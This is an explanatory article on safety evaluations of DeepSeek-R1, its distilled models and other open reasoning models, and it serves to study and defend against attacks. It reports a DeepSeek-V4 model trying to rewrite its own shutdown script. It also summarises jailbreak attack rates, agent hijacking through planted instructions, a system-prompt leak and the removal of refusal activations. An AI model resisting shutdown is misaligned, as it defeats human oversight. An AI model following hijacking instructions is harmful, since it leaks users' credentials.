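# Safety assessments of DeepSeek-R1, its distilled models and other open reasoning models

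## Open reasoning models and how their safety is tested

An open-weight model is a language model whose trained parameters, or weights, are published so that anyone with the hardware can download, run and alter it. A reasoning model is one trained to write out a long chain of thought before its answer. DeepSeek-R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025, is both. It did about as well as OpenAI's closed model o1 on competition mathematics, and its MIT licence lets users modify it and build commercial products on it. Other Chinese companies and OpenAI have since released open reasoning models.

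University groups, security firms, government bodies and the developers themselves have tested these models for safety. Most of the tests check whether a model refuses a harmful request, and whether it still refuses when someone rewrites the request as a jailbreak, a prompt meant to get around the model's training. Some testers also count over-refusals, in which a model declines a harmless request. Safety flaws matter more in open models because a developer can quickly patch its own website but cannot recall weights that people have already downloaded.

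### The models

A reasoning model writes a chain of thought, or reasoning trace, before its final answer, and special markers separate the two. In *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025) point out that a model without a trace has to refuse or comply with its first words, whereas a reasoning model can decide at any point in the trace. To test whether the trace affects the decision, they had four open models each write five traces for each of 1,946 harmful and borderline prompts, then sampled five answers from every trace. Answers from the same trace agreed with one another considerably more than answers that shared only a prompt. The same model can therefore refuse a request on one run and comply on the next, depending on the trace it produces.

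Many of the smaller open reasoning models are made by distillation, which means training a small model (the student) on the outputs of a larger one (the teacher). DeepSeek released six students of R1 alongside R1. The table lists the main models that testers have examined. It also includes DeepSeek-V3, which is R1's non-reasoning counterpart, and the latest open release in Alibaba's Qwen family.

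| Model | Developer | Release |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek | December 2024 |
| DeepSeek-R1 and its six distilled models | DeepSeek | January 2025 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528, an update of R1 | DeepSeek | May 2025 |
| gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b | OpenAI | August 2025 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | DeepSeek | August 2025 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Moonshot AI | November 2025 |
| DeepSeek V4 | DeepSeek | 2026 |
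| GLM-5.2 | Z.ai | 2026 |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI | 2026 |
| Qwen4-35B-A3B | Alibaba | December 2026 |

Alibaba kept the weights of its flagship model, Qwen4-Max, closed when it launched on 16 November 2026, as Stan (2026) reported in *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights*. The open model, Qwen4-35B-A3B, is much smaller, with 35 billion parameters, of which about 3 billion are active at a time. Developers can set its reasoning effort to any of four levels or switch reasoning off, according to TechNode's *Alibaba opens Qwen4-35B-A3B with multimodal input and million-token context* (2026). A safety result for such a model means little unless the tester reports whether reasoning was on.

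### How DeepSeek trained R1, and where safety came in

DeepSeek trained both R1 and V3 from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a network of 671 billion parameters that it had trained on 14.8 trillion tokens (words and pieces of words), mostly Chinese and English. The base network could continue a text but had not been trained as an assistant. V3 went through supervised fine-tuning (training on example answers) and reinforcement learning, in which a model generates answers, a reward scores them, and training makes the high-scoring kind more likely. R1 was trained separately from the base network, not by adding reasoning to V3, but DeepSeek reused some of V3's example answers for R1 and had V3 rewrite or grade parts of R1's training data. When R1 and V3 score differently on a safety test, the cause could be R1's reasoning trace or any other difference resulting from their separate training.

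*DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), the company's own paper on the model, first describes an experiment called R1-Zero, which applied reinforcement learning directly to the base network without example answers. For each question, the model wrote 16 responses, and training favoured those that scored above the group's average. The reward depended on whether the answer to a mathematics, code or logic problem was correct and whether the trace was placed between the proper markers; it did not take harm into account. Over 10,400 training steps, the model's accuracy on AIME 2024, an American school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and its traces grew longer without anyone telling it to write more.

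R1-Zero's traces were hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. For R1 itself, DeepSeek went back to the base network and used a longer sequence:

1. Supervised fine-tuning on a few thousand examples with readable, conversational traces.
2. Reinforcement learning on reasoning problems, with an extra reward for keeping the trace in one language.
3. Supervised fine-tuning, again from the base network, on about 800,000 examples, roughly 600,000 of them reasoning problems and 200,000 other tasks such as writing, translation and factual questions.
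4. A final round of reinforcement learning, 1,700 steps long, which mixed reasoning problems with rewards for helpfulness and harmlessness.

Only the last of these includes a dedicated safety reward, and only near its end. DeepSeek added general prompts and the rewards based on human preferences in the final 400 of the 1,700 steps.

DeepSeek first collected 106,000 prompts with model-written responses and labelled each response safe or unsafe under its own guidelines. It used these examples to train the safety reward model, a separate network that takes a response and returns a score. Another 12,000 harmlessness questions were set aside for R1's reinforcement learning, in which R1 answered questions, the reward model scored the answers, and the scores were used to adjust R1's weights. Guo and colleagues do not say whether the two sets overlap. They report that the harmlessness score covered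 both the reasoning trace and the final answer, while the helpfulness score covered only the final answer.

R1 was probably never trained on most of the 12,000 harmlessness questions. Each step of the earlier reinforcement round used 32 questions, and the final round kept most of the earlier settings. At that rate, 400 steps would use 12,800 questions, drawn from the harmlessness set, 66,000 helpfulness questions and the reasoning problems. DeepSeek stopped early because more steps on a preference reward can lead to reward hacking, where a model exploits flaws in the scorer to earn high rewards. In the case that Guo and colleagues document, rewards from the helpfulness scorer kept rising while the model's performance on programming contests fell.

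The distilled models received less safety training than R1. DeepSeek fine-tuned six existing models on the same 800,000 examples from step 3 without reinforcement learning, so the safety reward was never applied to them. The examples also predate that reward. DeepSeek generated the reasoning portion with the version of R1 that existed after step 2, and kept responses that had a correct answer and a readable trace. The published breakdown lists mathematics, code, science, logic and a "general" category of 177,812 examples, but no safety category. The data reused from V3 may have included some refusals, but Yamaguchi and colleagues, who studied two of the distilled models, also found no documented safety training for them.

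A student's tendency to refuse may therefore come largely from its parent. Four of the parents are Qwen models from Alibaba (Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Qwen2.5-14B and Qwen2.5-32B) and two are Llama models from Meta (Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct). Only Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct is an "Instruct" version, meaning that Meta had already trained it to behave as an assistant.

Other developers address safety at different points in the process. OpenAI trained gpt-oss-20b with deliberative alignment, which trains the model to recall and apply written safety policies in its reasoning trace, then gives it rewards from a judge that takes safety into account.

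### The steps of a safety test

Almost every published assessment of these models follows the same sequence, and the choices made along the way can change the final number considerably. *Towards Understanding the Safety Boundaries of DeepSeek Models* (Ying, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) is an example.

The tester starts with a prompt set, a list of requests that a safe model should decline or handle with care. Ying and colleagues wrote one called CNSafe, with 3,100 test cases in Chinese and English. They took its 5 categories and 31 subcategories from a Chinese security standard for generative AI services, so the categories include "violation of core socialist values" as well as discrimination, commercial misconduct and infringement of people's rights. HarmBench, a widely used public set, has a section on copyright. A model can look safe on one list and unsafe on another because the two are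 based on different definitions of harm.

Testers then either send the requests as they stand or wrap them in jailbreaks. Ying and colleagues did both, building a second set that combined CNSafe requests with common jailbreak methods. The results from the two sets describe how a model responds to users who simply ask and to users who try to get around its safeguards.

The tester then fixes the settings: the exact version of the model, who hosts it, any standing instructions, the maximum length of a response, and the temperature, a number that controls how much the output varies from run to run. Yamaguchi and colleagues used a temperature of 0.6. DeepSeek used the same value in its capability tests of R1, because it had found that removing the randomness made long outputs more repetitive and scores less stable. The length limit matters more for reasoning models than for others, since a reasoning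 trace can reach the limit before any answer appears. Yamaguchi and colleagues discarded such cases, whereas counting them as refusals would make a model look safer.

In early work, people labelled the model's responses, but thousands of long responses take a lot of work to read, so most testers now use an LLM judge, a second language model instructed to tell safe responses from unsafe ones. Ying and colleagues used two, GPT-4o and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct. Human reviewers also checked all of R1's and V3's responses to the jailbreak set and a sample of the other responses. Judges make mistakes, and they differ in what they measure. Yamaguchi and colleagues used StrongREJECT, which scores only the final answer, from 0 to 1, based on how specific and convincing the help is. It would therefore pass a response that gives dangerous detail in its reasoning trace and then politely refuses.

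The labels finally become a rate. The usual one is the attack success rate, or ASR, which Ying and colleagues define as follows:

ASR = (number of unsafe responses ÷ total number of responses) × 100%

Suppose a model responds to 200 harmful requests and the judge marks 30 responses unsafe. The attack success rate (ASR) is 30 ÷ 200, or 15%. If the tester repeats the run with a jailbreak around each request and the judge marks 110 responses unsafe, the ASR is 55%. Some studies instead report the share of safe responses, here 85% and 45%. The term "attack success rate" can mislead, because researchers also use it for plain requests with no jailbreak. The ASR also doesn't distinguish refusals from safe answers. In the first run, a model that refused the other 170 requests would score 15%, and so would a model that answered many of them with sensible warnings.

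### Weights, service and altered copies

Two testers can follow all of these steps correctly, both write "DeepSeek-R1" at the top of the page, and still have tested different things.

Testers can download a model's weights and run them on their own machines, where any refusal comes from the model's training. They can also use the developer's website or programming interface (API), where filters may surround the model. DeepSeek's service, for instance, has a risk control system that checks suspicious conversations and can withdraw an answer. The downloaded weights do not include those filters. A company that hosts R1 for its own customers may add its own filters or none at all, so describing a test as run "through an API" is not enough to show which filters were in place.

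A model can behave very differently when run from its weights than when used through the provider's service. According to 程 (2026), in *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源*, the Chinese safety organisation Concordia AI published an evaluation of DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813 in November 2026, which DeepSeek had commissioned. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) reports that, in that evaluation, the model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 40% of trials without the provider's guardrails and in 12% with them. This behaviour differs from answering a harmful request, but the question of whether filters were on applies to tests of both.

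Open models are difficult to compare with closed ones, which outsiders can normally reach only as a service. Guo and colleagues note that their figures for other companies' models reflect both the model's training and any external controls the company runs. Comparing those figures with results for R1 run without such controls is still useful to someone deciding whether to run R1 without filters, but it cannot show which company trained its model more carefully.

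DeepSeek has since written the distinction into a release policy, published in December 2026, under which a model cleared for the hosted service does not automatically qualify for release as open weights. TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) reports that candidates for open release must also be tested without the service's safeguards, because downstream users could run them that way.

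The third possibility is a copy that a user has altered. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that further fine-tuning of a public model could undo its safety protections, and a test of the original weights cannot rule that out. Yamaguchi and colleagues weakened the protections of four models, including gpt-oss-20b, without fine-tuning. They found a pattern in the models' internal activity that accompanies refusal and removed it while the models ran. All four then complied with harmful requests more often. The method worked less reliably than it does on models without a reasoning trace, and it typically lowered the altered models' scores on ordinary reasoning tasks by 5% to 30%.

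## Outside jailbreak tests of DeepSeek-R1

### The Cisco and University of Pennsylvania test

On 31 January 2025, Cisco's blog published a test in which R1 failed to block any of 50 harmful requests. The researchers came from the University of Pennsylvania and Robust Intelligence, an AI security firm owned by Cisco.

The researchers picked the 50 requests at random from HarmBench, whose 400 entries cover seven kinds of harm, including cybercrime, misinformation and illegal activities. They then attacked R1 and five other models with an algorithm that writes jailbreaks. Software detected refusals, and people checked the jailbreaks that seemed to have worked. The assessment cost less than $50.

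Cisco defines the attack success rate (ASR) as the share of requests for which the algorithm found a jailbreak. This is a standard measure for jailbreak tests, but it differs from the formula that Ying and colleagues used, which counts every response. By Cisco's measure, R1 could refuse several versions of a request and still fail on it if one version eventually worked. An ASR of 100% therefore means that an attacker with suitable software can get an answer to nearly anything on the list, not that R1 complies whenever someone asks for something harmful. Some press coverage missed this distinction. Dyos (2025), in *Researchers say they had a ‘100% attack success rate’ on jailbreak attempts*, described the 50 requests as common jailbreak prompts, but they were plain requests from HarmBench for which the algorithm then found jailbreaks.

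The researchers set the temperature to 0 to make their results reproducible. Temperature only controls how much the output varies, but ITPro's *DeepSeek R1 has taken the world by storm* took the setting to mean that the models were following their safety guardrails as strictly as possible. Cisco's post doesn't say whether the team ran R1 from its weights or through DeepSeek's service, but in either case no filter stopped the attack.

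### How much 50 requests can show

ITPro reported the ASR for each of the six models. The table adds the number of requests each rate represents and a 95% confidence interval, the range of true rates reasonably compatible with the result.

| Model | Requests jailbroken, of 50 | ASR | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 50 | 100% | 93–100% |
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | 48 | 96% | 87–99% |
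| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | 43 | 86% | 74–93% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (Google) | 32 | 64% | 50–76% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Anthropic) | 18 | 36% | 24–50% |
| o1-preview (OpenAI) | 13 | 26% | 16–40% |

The figure for Claude corrects the 26% given by ITPro. SecurityWeek's *DeepSeek Compared to ChatGPT, Gemini in AI Jailbreak Test* puts every model other than R1 and o1-preview between 36% and 96%, and Claude had the lowest rate of that group, so its rate was 36%. ITPro's own breakdown supports the higher number, with the attack on Claude working for 87.5% of cybercrime requests and about 26% of the others. If eight of the 50 requests concerned cybercrime, those rates correspond to 7 of 8 and 11 of 42, for a total of 18 of 50, or 36%.

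The intervals use Wilson's method, which suits small samples and rates close to 0% or 100%. For an observed rate p from n requests, the two ends of the interval are:

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] ÷ (1 + z²/n)

Here z is 1.96, the value for 95% confidence. When p is 100%, the lower end simplifies to n ÷ (n + z²), which for 50 requests is 50 ÷ 53.84, or 92.9%. The algorithm jailbroke R1 on every request in the sample, but it might still fail on up to about 7% of requests like those in HarmBench.

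The intervals for R1 and o1-preview are more than 50 percentage points apart, so chance in the choice of requests can't explain the difference between them. The difference between R1 and Llama 3.1 405B could easily be due to chance. If both models received the same 50 requests, their results differed on only two, and both times the jailbreak worked on R1 but failed on Llama. If two equally vulnerable models differed on two requests, both differences would favour the same model half the time. R1 and GPT-4o differed on seven requests, all in GPT-4o's favour. With equally vulnerable models, all seven would favour the same model only 1 time in 64. The test therefore gives good evidence that R1 was easier to jailbreak than four of the other models, but not that it was easier to jailbreak than Llama.

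These calculations account only for random variation in which requests were picked. A different attack, or a list with other kinds of harm, could change the rates by much more.

### Whether cheap training caused the result

Cisco suggested that DeepSeek may have weakened R1's safeguards by training it cheaply. The methods it named were distillation, reinforcement learning and having the model check its own reasoning. ITPro pointed out that no direct evidence linked the methods to the result.

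The test could not show whether a cheap training method weakens safety, because its six models came from five companies and differed in size, training data, safety training and probably external filters, as well as in cost. A test that could show this would train the same base model in a cheap way and an expensive way, give both versions the same safety training, and then attack them.

Cisco's own results also fit the suggestion poorly. The most resistant model, o1-preview, is also a reasoning model, while Llama 3.1 405B, which has no reasoning trace, did almost as badly as R1. GPT-4o failed on 43 requests, although Cisco contrasts its developer, OpenAI, with DeepSeek as a company that spends billions. Distillation is an especially weak explanation because Cisco describes it as the way DeepSeek made smaller models from R1, a process that does not change R1 itself.

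A simpler explanation is that DeepSeek did little safety training. It used a dedicated safety reward only in the last 400 steps of R1's final training round. A reader commenting on Cisco's post also suggested that DeepSeek had put little or no emphasis on safety. The test is consistent with this explanation but can't confirm it.

### Other attacks and smaller gaps

Four days after Cisco's post, the same six researchers released *Adversarial Reasoning at Jailbreaking Time* (Sabbaghi, Kassianik and colleagues, 2025). They used language models to write and refine attack prompts, tried them on 50 HarmBench requests and checked the successes by hand. The attacks again succeeded on 100% of requests to DeepSeek's model, but they also succeeded on 56% of requests to o1-preview, more than double the 26% in Cisco's post. The 95% interval for the 56% result is 42% to 69%, which does not overlap with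 the interval for Cisco's 26%.

The gap between DeepSeek's model and o1-preview fell from 74 points to 44 within a week because the attack changed. DeepSeek's rate was already 100% and could not rise. A 100% rate doesn't show how easily an attack breaks a model, so a weaker attack would be more useful for comparing R1 with Llama or GPT-4o.

In *Illusory Safety*, Murphy, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues (2025) from the AI safety organisation FAR.AI tried about a dozen known jailbreaks on R1 and its 70-billion-parameter distilled version, as well as on GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Pro. They concluded that R1 was "somewhat less robust" than the others, with differences that varied a lot between jailbreaks. R1 stood out most on non-violent crimes such as fraud, vandalism and cybercrime.

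The same study shows that a test with plain requests can reveal little about how models respond to jailbreaks. With no jailbreak, the distilled model and the three closed models refused nearly everything, and the highest harmfulness score on StrongREJECT was 6%, for Gemini. Most of the jailbreaks raised the scores to some degree. Murphy and colleagues also found that one automated method sometimes turned a harmful request into a fairly harmless one. The model answered it, and the LLM judge scored the answer as harmful. An automated attack can therefore look more successful than it is unless people read the results, as they did in both tests by the Cisco and Pennsylvania team.

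In *A Comprehensive Security Analysis of Jailbreak Resilience in GPT and DeepSeek Models*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2025) ran seven attack methods on 510 HarmBench behaviours against DeepSeek's models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. DeepSeek's models partly resisted computer-optimised attacks but were more vulnerable to prompts written by people. GPT-4 Turbo resisted both kinds of attack more consistently.

These results may differ from the 100% that Cisco's automated attack achieved because the attacks were different. One of the attacks that DeepSeek's models partly resisted was a variant of TAP, an older method from Cisco's own team, and Cisco says the algorithm it used on R1 goes beyond TAP. Wu and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 Turbo did better because OpenAI had put more work into safety training. A comparison of finished models can't confirm this or Cisco's suggestion about cost.

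### The comparison with o3-mini

Arrieta, Ugarte and colleagues (2025), in *o3-mini vs DeepSeek-R1*, tested prompts closer to what an ordinary user might type. They used their own tool, ASTRAL, in which a language model writes harmful prompts in varied styles, such as slang, misspellings, role-play and technical language. ASTRAL produced three prompts for every combination of 6 writing styles, 5 persuasion techniques and 14 categories of harm, or 1,260 in all. It can also draw on recent news, so many of the prompts, written in November 2024, refer to events such as the US elections.

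The team counted 151 unsafe responses (12.0%) from the model they call DeepSeek-R1 and 15 (1.2%) from OpenAI's o3-mini. The 95% intervals are 10% to 14% for the first and 0.7% to 2.0% for the second.

Arrieta and colleagues tested the 70-billion-parameter distilled model rather than R1 itself because their computer could not handle anything larger. This model is based on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, has about a tenth of R1's parameters, and was not trained with R1's safety reward. R1 could therefore score higher or lower than 12% on the same prompts.

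The comparison with o3-mini also has a problem. OpenAI had given the team early access to a test version as part of its safety testing programme, but only through its API. A filter there rejected 565 of the 1,260 prompts (44.8%), apparently before they reached the model, and the team counted every rejection as a safe response. They acknowledge that they were comparing OpenAI's whole system with a bare model.

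o3-mini gave 15 unsafe responses to the 695 prompts that were not blocked, or 2.2%. It is not known how it would have answered the 565 that were. To match the distilled model's total, it would have had to respond unsafely to 136 of them, or 24%. That seems unlikely given how well it did on the rest, but the filter may have removed the hardest prompts.

Older OpenAI models offer a fairer comparison, because the same team had tested them on the same prompts before OpenAI's API had this filter. The LLM judge, GPT-3.5, flagged 59 responses from GPT-4 and 79 from GPT-4o. It flagged 161 from the distilled DeepSeek model before human review. By that measure, the DeepSeek model gave about twice as many unsafe responses as GPT-4o, much less than the tenfold difference with o3-mini.

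The researchers read every response that the judge had marked unsafe or uncertain. They confirmed 148 of the 161 flagged responses from the DeepSeek model and 13 of the 20 from o3-mini, then added three uncertain responses from the DeepSeek model and two from o3-mini. They did not read the responses marked safe, so both totals may be too low. They also warn that another team might judge safety differently. Their example is civilian gun use, which many Europeans regard with more suspicion than people in some other countries do.

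The distilled model did worst on financial and property crime, followed by violence, terrorism and hate speech. It was safer on child abuse, self-harm and sexual content. Role-play and technical language drew the most unsafe responses. Prompts using slang or uncommon dialects made up a third of the total but accounted for only 8% of the unsafe responses. The choice of persuasion technique made little difference.

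### Reports from security firms

Other security firms published findings on DeepSeek in the same weeks. According to SecurityWeek, experts noticed that jailbreaks other developers had long since patched still worked on DeepSeek's models. The threat intelligence firm Kela was among those that tested R1. Researchers also got DeepSeek's chatbot to reveal its system prompt, the hidden instructions that guide its behaviour. SecurityWeek noted that DeepSeek fixed the leak after the researchers reported it.

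Promptfoo's *DeepSeek R1 Security Report* gives R1 an average pass rate of 53.5% across 39 test categories. R1 passed 75% of tests in security and access control, 56% in trust and safety, and 48% in compliance and legal matters. It failed every test from one collection of known prompt injections, which are inputs meant to override a model's instructions. The overall average is hard to compare with an attack success rate because it also includes tests of whether a model might embarrass a company's brand.

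These firms have a commercial interest in the results, since a frightening one can bring them customers. Cisco says its method resembles the one in its AI Defense product, and its post advises companies to buy third-party protection. Promptfoo sells software for testing models, and Enkrypt AI's *DeepSeek Safety Report* relies on the company's own testing product, Sentry. Their numbers may still be right, but this is a good reason to look for tests by people with nothing to sell. Murphy and colleagues and Wu and colleagues both found DeepSeek's models weaker than leading closed models, but by a smaller margin than Cisco reported. Arrieta and colleagues published their prompts and the models' responses, so others can check the labels.

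### The US government's evaluation

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is the US government's AI testing body and part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). On 30 September 2025 it published an evaluation of three DeepSeek models: R1, its May 2025 update R1-0528, and V3.1. It compared them with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4.

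NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that R1-0528 responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests when CAISI used a common jailbreaking technique, compared with 8% for the US models. *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025) gives ranges of 95% to 100% for DeepSeek and 5% to 12% for the US models when CAISI used public jailbreaks, but does not separate R1 from the other DeepSeek models.

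Using a published jailbreak takes much less skill than running an attack algorithm. In that respect, CAISI's 94% result is more worrying than Cisco's 100%, because almost anyone could copy the attack CAISI used.

CAISI's later *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) gives more detail on how CAISI picks attacks. CAISI tried 30 public jailbreaks on each model and reported results for the one that worked best on that model. This is fairer than using the same jailbreak on every model, because a jailbreak that works on one may fail on another. The test used only 30 malicious cyber requests, but even with a sample that small, rates of 94% and 8% would have 95% intervals of roughly 80% to 98% and 2% to 23%. A gap as wide as the one between R1-0528 and the US models would therefore still be clear.

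Filters are a more serious complication. Ticong reports that CAISI ran the models' weights locally, but it can only have done this with the open models, because OpenAI and Anthropic don't release the weights of GPT-5 or Opus 4. Those two companies may have filters around their services, which DeepSeek's locally run weights didn't have.

One of the US models, gpt-oss, also has public weights. If Ticong's range of 5% to 12% includes it, an open model with no outside filter complied with at most 12% of the requests. In that case, filters could not explain most of the gap, and the more likely cause is how the developers trained their models.

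NIST published the findings with a statement from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick that American AI "dominates", a framing critics have disputed. NIST also reported that DeepSeek's models echoed misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives four times as often as the US models.

### Hijacked agents

CAISI also tested the models as agents, systems that carry out tasks with tools such as email and a web browser. CAISI explains that in agent hijacking, an attacker plants instructions in material the agent will read, such as an email or a website, to make it do something harmful. The user is the victim of a hijacking, whereas a jailbreak usually helps a user who wants to misuse a model. Hijacking is therefore a risk even for a company that trusts all its staff.

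To test for hijacking, an evaluator gives the agent an ordinary task in a simulated workplace, hides an attacker's instructions in the data, and checks whether the agent follows them. Earlier CAISI experiments used AgentDojo, an open-source framework from ETH Zurich with simulated office, travel, Slack and banking environments. In its 2026 assessment of GLM-5.2, CAISI counted an agent as hijacked even if it completed only part of the attacker's task. It also picked the strongest attack against each model on one set of scenarios and measured that attack's success rate on another, so that a lucky run during selection would not inflate the reported rate.

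Agents built on R1-0528 were on average 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions as agents built on the US frontier models, according to NIST. In the simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, downloaded and ran malware, and passed on users' login details.

A ratio of 12 could mean a rise from 1% to 12% or from 5% to 60%, so the underlying rates matter. Ticong reports that R1 tried to send two-factor login codes to the attacker in 37% of tests, against 4% for US models. Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns* reports that V3.1 sent phishing emails 48% of the time, while the leading US model sent none. At these rates, an agent that runs on either DeepSeek model and regularly reads messages from strangers would be unsafe unless something outside the model limited its actions.

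### Whether R1-0528 improved on R1

NIST calls R1-0528 DeepSeek's "most secure model", which places it ahead of both R1 and the newer V3.1. But R1-0528 still complied with 94% of malicious requests under the common jailbreak, so the update can have reduced the original R1's compliance rate by at most six percentage points.

By contrast, Promptfoo's *DeepSeek R1 (May 28th Update) Security Report* gives R1-0528 an average pass rate of 40.4%, down from 53.5% for R1. Scores fell from 56% to 39% in trust and safety, from 48% to 29% in compliance and legal matters, and from 75% to 68% in security and access control. The brand score stayed at 56%.

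The two results may not contradict each other, because CAISI's ranking covers jailbreaks and hijacking, while Promptfoo's average covers a much wider mix of behaviour. An update could make a model slightly harder to hijack but more willing to write violent content, one of the categories in which R1-0528 passed no tests. Moving from the original R1 to the May update is unlikely to make the model much harder to jailbreak.

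## What DeepSeek itself disclosed about safety

DeepSeek's own tests show a wider gap between R1 and GPT-4o than Cisco's test did. Under jailbreaks, R1 without filters gave unsafe responses 85.9% of the time and GPT-4o did so 30.4% of the time. In Cisco's test, the rates were 100% for R1 and 86% for GPT-4o. DeepSeek published its figures in September 2025, nearly eight months after releasing the weights. By then people had downloaded R1 10.9 million times from Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*.

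### The January 2025 release

The first version of *DeepSeek-R1*, released with the model weights, contains no safety test results. DeepSeek reported R1's scores on 20 benchmarks of knowledge, writing, coding, mathematics and Chinese, none of which measures harmful output. The weaknesses it planned to work on included language mixing and software engineering, but not safety.

DeepSeek described harmlessness as one aim of R1's final round of reinforcement learning. It mentioned safety again to explain why R1 answered fewer questions correctly than V3 (63.7% against 68.0%) on Chinese SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. DeepSeek attributed the lower score mainly to R1's tendency to refuse certain questions after its safety training, and estimated that R1 could have scored over 70% without that training. This loss of accuracy was the only effect of safety training that DeepSeek reported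 in January. It did not say which questions R1 refused.

The later version of *DeepSeek-R1* adds a score of 66.9% for the model before the final training round, so that round lowered the score by 3.2 points. The estimate of over 70% could still be right, because other rewards in the same round may have raised the score while the safety reward lowered it. To check, DeepSeek would have to repeat the round without the safety reward.

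### What peer review added

*Nature* published the peer-reviewed version on 17 September 2025. Scientific American reports that DeepSeek responded to reviewers' comments by adding clarifications about R1's training data and safety, so reviewers probably prompted at least some of the new safety material. Lewis Tunstall, an engineer at Hugging Face who reviewed the paper, welcomed the precedent and said that the risks of such systems are very hard to evaluate when companies don't share this kind of detail.

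DeepSeek acknowledges in the new version of the *DeepSeek-R1* paper, which includes an ethics and safety statement, that jailbreaks can make R1 produce dangerous content, such as plans for manufacturing explosives, and that R1's reasoning ability makes such plans more workable. The company rates the safety of R1 alone as "moderate", comparable to the May 2024 version of GPT-4o, and as "superior" when R1 runs with a risk control system.

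A longer safety report in the supplement describes that system and gives results from six public benchmarks, a set of in-house questions, translations of those questions into 50 languages, and a jailbreak test. It covers R1 and V3 but none of the six distilled models. DeepSeek also did not measure how much R1 would help someone trying to build a weapon, although its statement mentions that danger.

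DeepSeek made at least some of the comparisons after releasing R1. It took most of the public benchmark scores from HELM, an independent leaderboard, in April 2025, and one of the rival models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, came out a month after R1. These later comparisons can't have informed the decision to release the weights. DeepSeek may have run earlier tests, since it says it built the in-house questions to monitor the safety of its models.

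DeepSeek produced all of these results itself, except the HELM scores. In *Why Did I Criticize That AI Paper*, an AI governance researcher who published a critique of the R1 study recommends independent auditing, among other changes.

### How the risk control system works

The risk control system surrounds R1 on DeepSeek's official service and checks each exchange after R1 has answered:

1. Software compares the user's message with a fixed list of keywords that often appear in conversations about ethical or safety problems. If nothing matches, the answer stands.
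2. If a keyword matches, the system places the question and R1's answer in a prewritten prompt and sends it to DeepSeek-V3. The prompt tells V3 to act as a content safety manager and check the answer against 11 standards.
3. V3 writes a short analysis and lists the numbers of any standards that the answer breaks, or −1 if it breaks none.
4. The system uses that verdict to decide whether to withdraw the exchange.

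DeepSeek published the whole review prompt but not the keyword list. Several of the prompt's standards cover content that most testers would count as harmful, such as advice on making weapons, hacking or suicide. Others go much further, and say that an answer must comply with local policies and laws, must not teach people to get around network restrictions, and must not predict a stock market crash within the next six months. The prompt also instructs V3 to look out for jailbreaks and to treat unsafe content as a violation even when it comes with a disclaimer.

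The keyword search covers only the user's message, so the system never sends a harmful exchange to V3 if the request contains none of the listed words. Another weakness is that if the service displays an answer while R1 is generating it, the user may be able to read or copy it before the system withdraws it.

DeepSeek advises developers who offer R1 as a service to build a similar system. The January version of the paper gave no such advice.

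### Results with the system on and off

For the in-house test, DeepSeek wrote 20 questions in Chinese for each of 28 kinds of harm and translated them into English, for a total of 1,120. They cover discrimination, illegal acts, harm to people, and ethical problems in family life, marriage, education and work. A November 2024 version of GPT-4o labelled each response "safe" if it addressed the question and warned of the risks, "unsafe" if it broke ethical or safety standards, and "rejected" if it was a bare refusal or the filter had blocked it. DeepSeek compared a sample of these labels with human judgments and found more than 95% agreement.

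For the jailbreak test, DeepSeek combined questions from the same set at random with 2,232 jailbreak templates.

DeepSeek also ran HarmBench, the public benchmark that Cisco used. It replaced the usual judge, a small Llama model, with GPT-4o because the Llama model gave unreliable results. This makes its scores hard to compare with those from other evaluations. DeepSeek counted automatic refusals by a filter as safe.

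The table gives all results in percent. A higher HarmBench score is better, and a lower unsafe rate is better.

| Model | HarmBench safety score | Unsafe, direct questions | Unsafe, jailbreaks | Rejected, direct questions | Rejected, jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1, risk control off | 35.0 | 25.2 | 85.9 | 5.6 | 1.9 |
| R1, risk control on | 89.3 | 8.5 | 4.3 | 27.3 | 87.3 |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 72.7 | 22.0 | 30.4 | 17.1 | 57.3 |
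| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 83.3 | 10.7 | 26.2 | 3.6 | 21.9 |
| o1 | 84.0 | 9.0 | 12.1 | 50.4 | 79.8 |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 83.0 | 13.8 | 29.7 | 5.4 | 25.2 |

The figures for GPT-4o, Claude and o1 include any filters their companies run, so it is fairer to compare them with the row for R1 with risk control on.

On direct questions, the system cut R1's unsafe rate by 16.7 points but raised its rejection rate by 21.7. The extra five points of rejections must have come from answers the judge had labelled safe. If both rows describe the same set of answers, the system withdrew about 243 of them, 187 unsafe and 56 safe. All the questions were sensitive, so these numbers don't show how often the system would withdraw an answer to an ordinary question.

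The system missed about a third of the unsafe answers to direct questions but only about a twentieth of those to jailbreaks. This may be because the jailbreak templates contain words on the keyword list, or because they produce more obviously harmful answers, which V3 can recognise easily. If the keywords are the reason, the system would do worse against jailbreaks that avoid them, and the 4.3% rate would apply only to templates like DeepSeek's.

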